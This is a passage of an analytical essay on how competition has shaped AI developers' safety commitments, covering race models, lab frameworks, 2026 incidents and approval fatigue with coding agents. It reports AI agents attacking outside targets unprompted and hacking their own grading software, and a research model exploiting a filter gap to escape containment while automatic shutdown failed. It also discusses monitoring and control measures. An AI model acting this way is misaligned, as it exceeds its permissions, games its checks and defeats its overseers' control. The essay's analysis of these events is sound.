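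Gan presents these percentages as a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgment. Gan also did not measure how strongly labs respond to the prospect of winning. He assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then works out that the contest must be very strong to make that their best choice. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the accumulated danger by about 8.3 percentage points on Gan's scale. Impatience and the neglect of other labs' losses together justify refusing a reduction of only about 0.75 points, so the contest has to account for the rest.

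So the model shows how much competition would have to matter if labs race as fast as the scenario says, but it can't show that competition makes them race. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, this share falls to 69%, and it is smaller still if Gan removes the other cause first. If the race takes less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the assumed speed is not the labs' best choice, however strong the contest is.

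The advantage of slowing down over spending more on safety also depends heavily on Gan's assumptions about safety research. Half of all learning about safety accumulates with time and needs no dedicated computing power, and each extra month cuts the remaining danger by about 8%. Using five times as much computing power for safety speeds up learning by only 62%. These assumptions guarantee that 69 months will beat 18 months with a bigger safety budget. The assumptions may be right, since some research can't be hurried. But if many researchers working in parallel could learn much faster, or if studying weak models taught them little about strong ones, the common rule would have less of an advantage.

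In Gan, the labs also don't compete for customers. No lab can gain by being the one that people trust, so the 20 in the two-firm example would always move towards the faster lab. That assumption is reasonable for a catastrophe that would hurt everybody, whichever company they bought from, but it would be a poor one for chatbots that give bad medical advice, because a customer who is harmed can leave.

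Labs have more room for restraint in other models. Gan describes one by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms that share a risk of disaster decide how fast to advance. The firms may race for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found almost the opposite about secrecy. This may be because the teams in their model race only once, so knowledge of a rival is useful only for beating it, whereas firms that meet repeatedly can use that knowledge to check that the other is keeping to a bargain.

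### People instead of equations

All these models assume that labs calculate their interests correctly. People might be more scrupulous than that, or less.

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech let participants choose between money and saving the life of a laboratory mouse. When people decided alone, 46% were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less, compared with 72% when they bargained over the money with a buyer. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later pointed out, in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, that the people in the market had decided repeatedly, while those on their own had decided once. When participants on their own also decided repeatedly, their scruples weakened too. Repetition, through something like habituation, could therefore explain the weaker moral norm without any effect of the market.

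The experiment did not include a race. The closest evidence on races comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which players act for AI companies and governments. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games over four years. They report that races made the simulated world less stable, and that players reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. These findings are the impressions of the people who ran the games. No comparison group played without rivals, and the players had come to a game about the risks of AI.

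A more direct test would have people play the two-firm example for real money. Customers would favour the safeguard in one group and the cheaper or faster product in the other. If players in both groups dropped the safeguard equally often, rivalry itself would be the problem.

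## What has competition done to AI developers' safety commitments?

In the two-firm example, both firms drop the safeguard if dropping it wins sales, and both keep it if customers prefer it. AI developers have been making safety promises since about 2018, so we can now compare the example with their record. Promises and practice need to be examined separately, because a company can weaken a promise and leave its safeguards running, or leave the promise on its website while it rushes the testing.

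### Two promises that lapsed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam, and it hoped that other laboratories would also adopt staged release. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two Brown University graduate students published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of computing power. In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

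Competition of a sort helped end the staged release of GPT-2, because the students' copy had made further secrecy nearly pointless. But the feared flood of fake text had not come, so OpenAI could drop the precaution without ignoring a danger it still believed in. When OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers in 2020, it was selling access to the model, so caution and business interests both favored that choice.

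In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and a colleague explained the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. Nobody at Google argued that AI weapons had become less worrying since 2018. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to American defence work during 2024, so Google was nearly alone in abstaining by the time it dropped the pledge.

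### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind. Under the policy, if tests showed that a model had reached a given level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. If it could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release.

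Anthropic hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would put pressure on its own staff and start what it calls a race to the top, in which developers compete to be safer. Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and 11 companies in all have now followed Anthropic, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

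Anthropic's pause commitment had an exception from the beginning, in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was racing towards a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would first have to acknowledge this and press the US government to regulate. Many people had understood the commitment as a promise to stop, but it now depended on what competitors did. The change attracted little attention.

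On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Second, governments had moved slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that stronger models would need. RAND, a research institute, judged that nobody could currently meet the security standard it had described for keeping out the most capable state hackers.

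Competition is less prominent in these reasons than one might expect, though it underlies the last one. A monopolist couldn't have met RAND's standard in 2026 either, but it could have waited until it could. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason for dropping a pause, because Anthropic faced the same doubt in 2025 and applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

Anthropic justifies its new policy mainly by pointing to competition. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also acknowledged that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

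### What replaced the promise

Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in use. Whatever its rivals do, it remains committed to the protections it introduced in May 2025 for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. These include software that blocks dangerous requests and responses, limits on access, and security against theft. Staff can still report violations anonymously, and an outside party still checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

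The change turned the next security standard, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model, from a commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry. The new version also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing. By September both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

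Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, such as research projects on unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic grades its own progress towards these goals but is not bound to reach them. Every three to six months, Risk Reports explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are, what it is doing to address the danger, and why it is going ahead. They also cover models that it uses only internally, if these pose significantly more risk than its public ones.

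Both the old and new policies made the more demanding safeguards depend on competitors, so they look more alike than the headlines suggested. But the default changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals lagged, as long as it publicly admitted doing so. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. If nobody acts, the stronger safeguards no longer stay in place as they would have under the old policy.

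Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's revision but later came to support it, with reservations. They think it better to admit constraints than to keep a commitment the company won't honour, and no other leading developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must get outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without offering anything in return.

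Some friendly analysts were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Their view of Anthropic's behaviour is fair, but it reflects rather badly on the promise. Rivals that compete year after year can sustain a safeguard only if each believes the others will keep to it. If even friendly analysts doubted the most explicit promise in the industry, it can't have given OpenAI or Google much reason to hold back.

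### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had added its own exception ten months earlier, in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its conditions included acknowledging the change publicly and keeping its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under the revised framework, OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would instead handle that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use.

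Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has treated some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good if only one company adopts them. By March 2026, all three leading developers had tied their more burdensome precautions to what others did. Each of these conditions is reasonable by itself, since one company's safeguard is worth less if a competitor sells the same capability without it. Together, however, they let the least careful developer set the standard, because one reckless release, perhaps by a company that never published a framework, could give all three grounds to loosen theirs.

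These clauses are also hard to reconcile with a promise all three companies made in Seoul in May 2024. They were among sixteen companies that agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

### How well companies kept their word

Outsiders can't check most of these promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) used companies' public disclosures to score 16 of them on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only about half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its models well but disclosed nothing about it would also score zero, so the scores are better evidence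 of secrecy than of broken promises.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a slower pace of AI development, graded seven developers in its AI Safety Index of July 2025. Anthropic got the best overall mark, a C+, and no company scored higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades are experts' judgments of quality, so a company could get a poor one while keeping every promise it had made.

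Individual releases show the gap more clearly. In March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, although it had promised such reports for its major releases. Google called the launch experimental. The next month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months, and that people close to the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That may well be true, but testing time shrank as competition intensified, so efficiency is probably not the whole explanation.

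### The incidents of summer 2026

The direction changed after July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents were also trying to hack the software that graded their work. The incident did little economic damage.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, described what followed. The company stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then cleared each kind of work separately. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards, on the models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. On 7 August it decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have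 critical hacking abilities, and tightened its controls again. The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

This was a costly and voluntary slowdown by a company whose published policy had recently become more permissive, but it was less than the policy called for. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI halted only part of the work and let some Astra training continue under its strictest controls.

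Those controls failed within weeks. On 20 September a research model inside a restricted environment found a gap in the filter on web-address lookups and used it to consult an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. In August OpenAI had said that its teams should pause any activity they couldn't clear within 30 minutes. After the incident, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and abandoned that training run.

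### Four heads of laboratories agree

Eight days before that escape, on Saturday 12 September, the heads of the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how to control stronger ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons why he changed his mind. AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since the summer, and he feared that a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

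Dario Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators the access of an employee, with an office, a badge and a company laptop. Democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and on limits on the pace of development, and finally try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed by lunchtime, and Hassabis called the proposal the right direction that evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

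Most of this agreement required nothing of the companies. The exception was the evaluators, where the race to the top worked as intended. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since begun working with some evaluators. Slowing down together was harder, because rivals that agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. TechSpot reported that within two weeks the call to slow down had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

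OpenAI took two more precautions after its September pause. On 28 September it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model's greater persistence at tasks made unauthorised behaviour harder to rule out. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In October the company said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

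On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

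### An outside check on Anthropic

The Risk Reports were supposed to make up for the missing pause commitment, so their accuracy matters. METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November 2026 it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speedup. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated this acceleration.

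GovAI's analysts had worried in March that the new reports relied on self-reporting, and METR's finding supports that concern. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR in, which made the finding possible. But competition still limited what the public could learn, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up.

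METR's estimate also bore on one of Anthropic's thresholds. Under version 3.0, the threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In November, in an amended filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The old policy would have required an "affirmative case" that the risks were acceptable once a model could do the job of a junior researcher, which is a lower threshold. The new policy commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap.

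On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the loss of the pause commitment. According to The Next Web (November 2026), the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster. This range makes the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's view, but also harder to interpret, because the signatories can't all have wanted the same remedy. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the launch, and Coxon addressed them.

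### The delay of 30 November

Eleven days after the launch, Anthropic announced the kind of pause it no longer promised to make. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress was too slow (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would be a larger concession than a delay in training.

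Anthropic also said it would try a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

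Amodei called a six-week delay to a training run very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example supplied Gan's 75%, estimated the effect with its own model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two or three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is this short because the company's other research continues during the six weeks, so the training run uses better methods when it starts.

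The 14-day wait would probably do more than the other measure, though it sounds smaller. If Anthropic applied it to every model while AI was taking over the research, Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the point at which AI could do nearly all office work by about four weeks. The delays add up because each new model's wait holds up work on the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the same milestones by roughly two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland's group would like a far longer slowdown, so it has no motive to flatter Anthropic. He stresses that these median estimates are very uncertain, and his ranking of the two measures is more reliable than the number of days.

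Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This looks like the version of the two-firm example in which keeping the safeguard benefits the firm. But one day of trading, eleven days after the company's launch, is weak evidence. Investors may also have welcomed the prospect of regulation that the market leader had helped to write.

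### Capture, elections and China

In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, or "an election-season psyop", since the midterm elections were 51 days away. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed regulation but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader gains if everyone slows down, because its lead lasts longer.

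By Sacks's own test, the companies have done better than he expected. OpenAI stopped training later that month, and Anthropic announced its delay after the elections, though no law required either step. The timing still leaves room for suspicion. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the six weeks end at about the time the new Congress sits. Another asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computing power for the next stage, as it would have anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. The best reply in the thread was that moving many researchers out of model development is a sacrifice, whatever the training schedule.

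The capture theory fits some of Anthropic's proposals and not others. It fits compulsory testing and resident evaluators, which would burden small companies more than large ones. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes a federal law that would block most stricter state laws, and argues that companies should remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the rules. A company trying to use regulation to protect itself would ask for the opposite. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees on both points, though it calls Anthropic's idea of safety "woefully inadequate".

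Competition with China is the more serious objection to slowing down. Sacks and others argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts that premise. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, and he would not have them slow down by more than their lead. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The American and Chinese governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit the pace of development.

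### The parts that became law

Legislators have meanwhile turned one piece of the voluntary system into an obligation, the piece that companies found cheapest.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Companies that train models using computing power above a very high threshold and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

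New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

Both states let each company decide what its framework contains. Anthropic could therefore drop its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and it had written a separate document to comply with the law. Enforcement will depend on how precisely a company words its promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards hadn't applied. The penalties are also small for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81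 billion on the stock market in one day.

Europe has more power over AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice that explains how to do this. Signatories promise not to proceed with a model if they find its risks unacceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's sale.

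A form of pause commitment therefore survives in European regulation, though Anthropic's own policy no longer includes one. The signatories still write the criteria for what is acceptable, subject to the Commission's view, so a company under pressure could loosen the criteria without changing the commitment. The state laws face a different threat, because Washington has repeatedly debated whether federal law should override them (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

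### What came before each change

| Change | Effect | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | New promise | Staff protests |
| Full release of GPT-2, 2019 | Precaution ended | An outside copy, little sign of misuse |
| Google deletes its pledge, 2025 | Promise dropped | Rivals' defence work, politics |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Promise loosened | Rivals |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, 2026 | Promise loosened | Rivals, politics, ambiguous tests |
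| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Practice tightened | Its own incidents |
| Resident evaluators, September 2026 | New promise | OpenAI's July incident, faster progress, a resignation |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Practice tightened | Critics, staff, the prospect of legislation |
| California, New York and EU rules | Legal minimum | Companies' own frameworks |

In every case in the table, competition from rivals preceded the loosening of a safety commitment, even for GPT-2 if two graduate students count as rivals. This is partly because companies choose which reasons to publish, and blaming competitors sounds better than admitting they wanted the revenue. Anthropic's delay is the hardest case to classify. Amodei ruled out an incident as the cause, and the criticism, the staff departures and the approach of Congress all fell within the same few weeks, so the timing doesn't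 show which of them led to the delay.

Competition has also helped safety in some ways. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name a practice mainly to please their new employer, which would mislead rivals about what matters to staff. Even so, the shortage of good researchers gives developers a reason to compete on safety, whereas few social networks had a similar reason to compete on privacy.

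Incidents changed behaviour more than written policy did. OpenAI made its policy more permissive in 2025 and then stopped its most valuable work twice in two months. Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to delay training, it delayed a training run. The weakness of restraint that a company hasn't promised is that the company sets the terms. Anthropic chose the length of its delay and will decide in January whether the safety work is good enough to end the delay. It can then return to full speed without breaking a promise.

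## How far does the privacy comparison carry over to AI safety?

The comparison is closest for ordinary users. Coding agents are AI programs that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Until recently, they usually asked permission before doing anything that might cause damage, much as Android phones once did before installing an app. Having a person approve each risky step is itself a safety norm, and it works only if people read what they approve.

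### Approving without looking

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked before every command and every file change, but users could turn the questions off for a whole session. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keener on automation from the start, in which case part of the rise comes from who kept using the product rather than from people changing their habits.

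By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. The option that turned off every check had "dangerously" in its name. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

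Anthropic's engineers call this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by handing most approvals to software. In OpenAI's Codex, a second AI agent can now review risky actions, and sessions in this mode stop for a person about 200 times less often (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026). Anthropic previewed its own version, auto mode, in March. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps.

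Anthropic defends the change with an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so a person checking after auto mode would have added very little.

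The testers had no code of their own at stake, and developers who do may be more careful. But Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since agents that run for hours without stopping use more of what it sells.

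The norm of human approval has eroded by the definition used for the privacy cases, because it no longer constrains what most agents do. The software checks that replaced it may still be safer, but users have lost a check that the seller doesn't control. Apple's location prompts restrained other companies' apps, whereas in auto mode Anthropic's software checks Anthropic's own product.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study from outside the AI companies, examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's permission request gave the user too little information to judge it. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the file contains. Because the study covers only reported problems, it can't show whether agents cause trouble more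 often when they act without asking.

### Fatigue or earned trust?

People may approve more because agents have earned their trust, or because they are tired of being asked. In February Anthropic favoured the first explanation. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic took as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). These reasons show that people were checking the quality of the work, but are little evidence of whether they were looking out for danger.

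*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were about as likely to do this (61%) as the rest (67%). The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who knew of none. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

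If developers were adjusting their trust to the evidence, bad news should have made them more careful. Keenness could explain the gap, because keen users hear more news and also approve more. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but these are rough measures of keenness. The developers were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, hurried answers and suspected bots.

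*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to shared software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their record and 36.8% in the second, and their comments became fewer and shorter. Their approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so they hadn't become more lenient in general.

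Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, arguing that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. But a sensible reviewer spends less time on work that has proved reliable, and better code leaves less to comment on. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, and the makers updated the agents during the study.

An experiment could separate the two explanations, fatigue and trust. Researchers would send some developers many requests and others few, all from the same agent, and plant the same dangerous command among each group's requests. They would then hold the number of requests constant and vary how many mistakes the agent had made. If fatigue is the cause, vigilance should depend on the number of requests. If trust is the cause, vigilance should depend on the agent's record and recover when an unfamiliar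 agent replaces a familiar one.

Anthropic's paid study comes close to the first half of this. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fifty harmless requests are some evidence that the next one is harmless too, but anyone still reading would have refused an obviously dangerous command. Fatigue therefore explains the approval of single requests better than trust does, though trust may well explain the larger decision to give agents longer tasks. Users can still pay attention when a question seems worth it, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

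### Chatbot defaults and advertising

Chatbot makers have also changed their privacy defaults, much as Facebook did. Until 2025 Anthropic trained its models on a person's conversations with Claude only if that person had opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, records that from 25 September Anthropic could use them unless the person opted out. In *Updates to our consumer terms*, Anthropic said it would keep data for 30 days, or for five years "if you allow us" to train on it, and under the new default, leaving the setting unchanged counted as allowing it.

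In Anthropic's favour, it said the data would help with safety as well as with improving its models, and its setting gave users a real way to refuse, unlike Facebook's 2010 screen for converting profile entries. But heise online's *Opt-out required* noted that Anthropic had until then distinguished itself from competitors by not training on chats. The change removed one of the few privacy differences between the main chatbots.

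OpenAI then turned to advertising, which Sam Altman had called a last resort for the company in 2024. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)). That is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or more weekly users, which leaves plenty of room to show more. In early October the company added advertisements with pictures and better tools for measuring their effect (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026)). Two weeks later, it reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

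Anthropic took the opposite course on advertising, running commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl that promised Claude would not carry ads. Users notice an ad in a conversation but can't see whether the conversation has gone into training. The protection Anthropic promoted was therefore visible to its customers, unlike the one it gave up. This fits the narrower version of Srinivasan's argument about Facebook, that competition protects the kinds of privacy users can compare.

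### Worry and use

In a late September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%), while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A CBS News poll in September found that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*).

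The pollsters asked their questions two weeks after the heads of the big AI laboratories had called for a slower pace, so some of the worry may fade as the news does. People also mean different things by "too fast". One truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and a slowdown designed to prevent a catastrophe might not protect his job.

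There is little sign that this concern reduces AI use. OpenAI counted more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users at the end of August and more than 1.2 billion in October, after weeks of unusually alarming publicity about the industry. The figures are worldwide and the poll was American, so they can't show what worried people did. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers provides more direct evidence. More concerned developers didn't use more safeguards, though they were more likely to have some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details before prompting. Nobody seems to have followed the same people over time to see whether those who become worried use AI less.

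The 64% would have little reason to give up ChatGPT, since one person who quits loses a useful tool without slowing OpenAI down, much like a student who quits TikTok while everyone else stays. Their continued use is therefore poor evidence that they don't mean what they say. They do lack a way to act on their view politically. In Labow's poll, the most common answer to which party would handle AI better was "neither", at 39%.

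### Two promises and six factors

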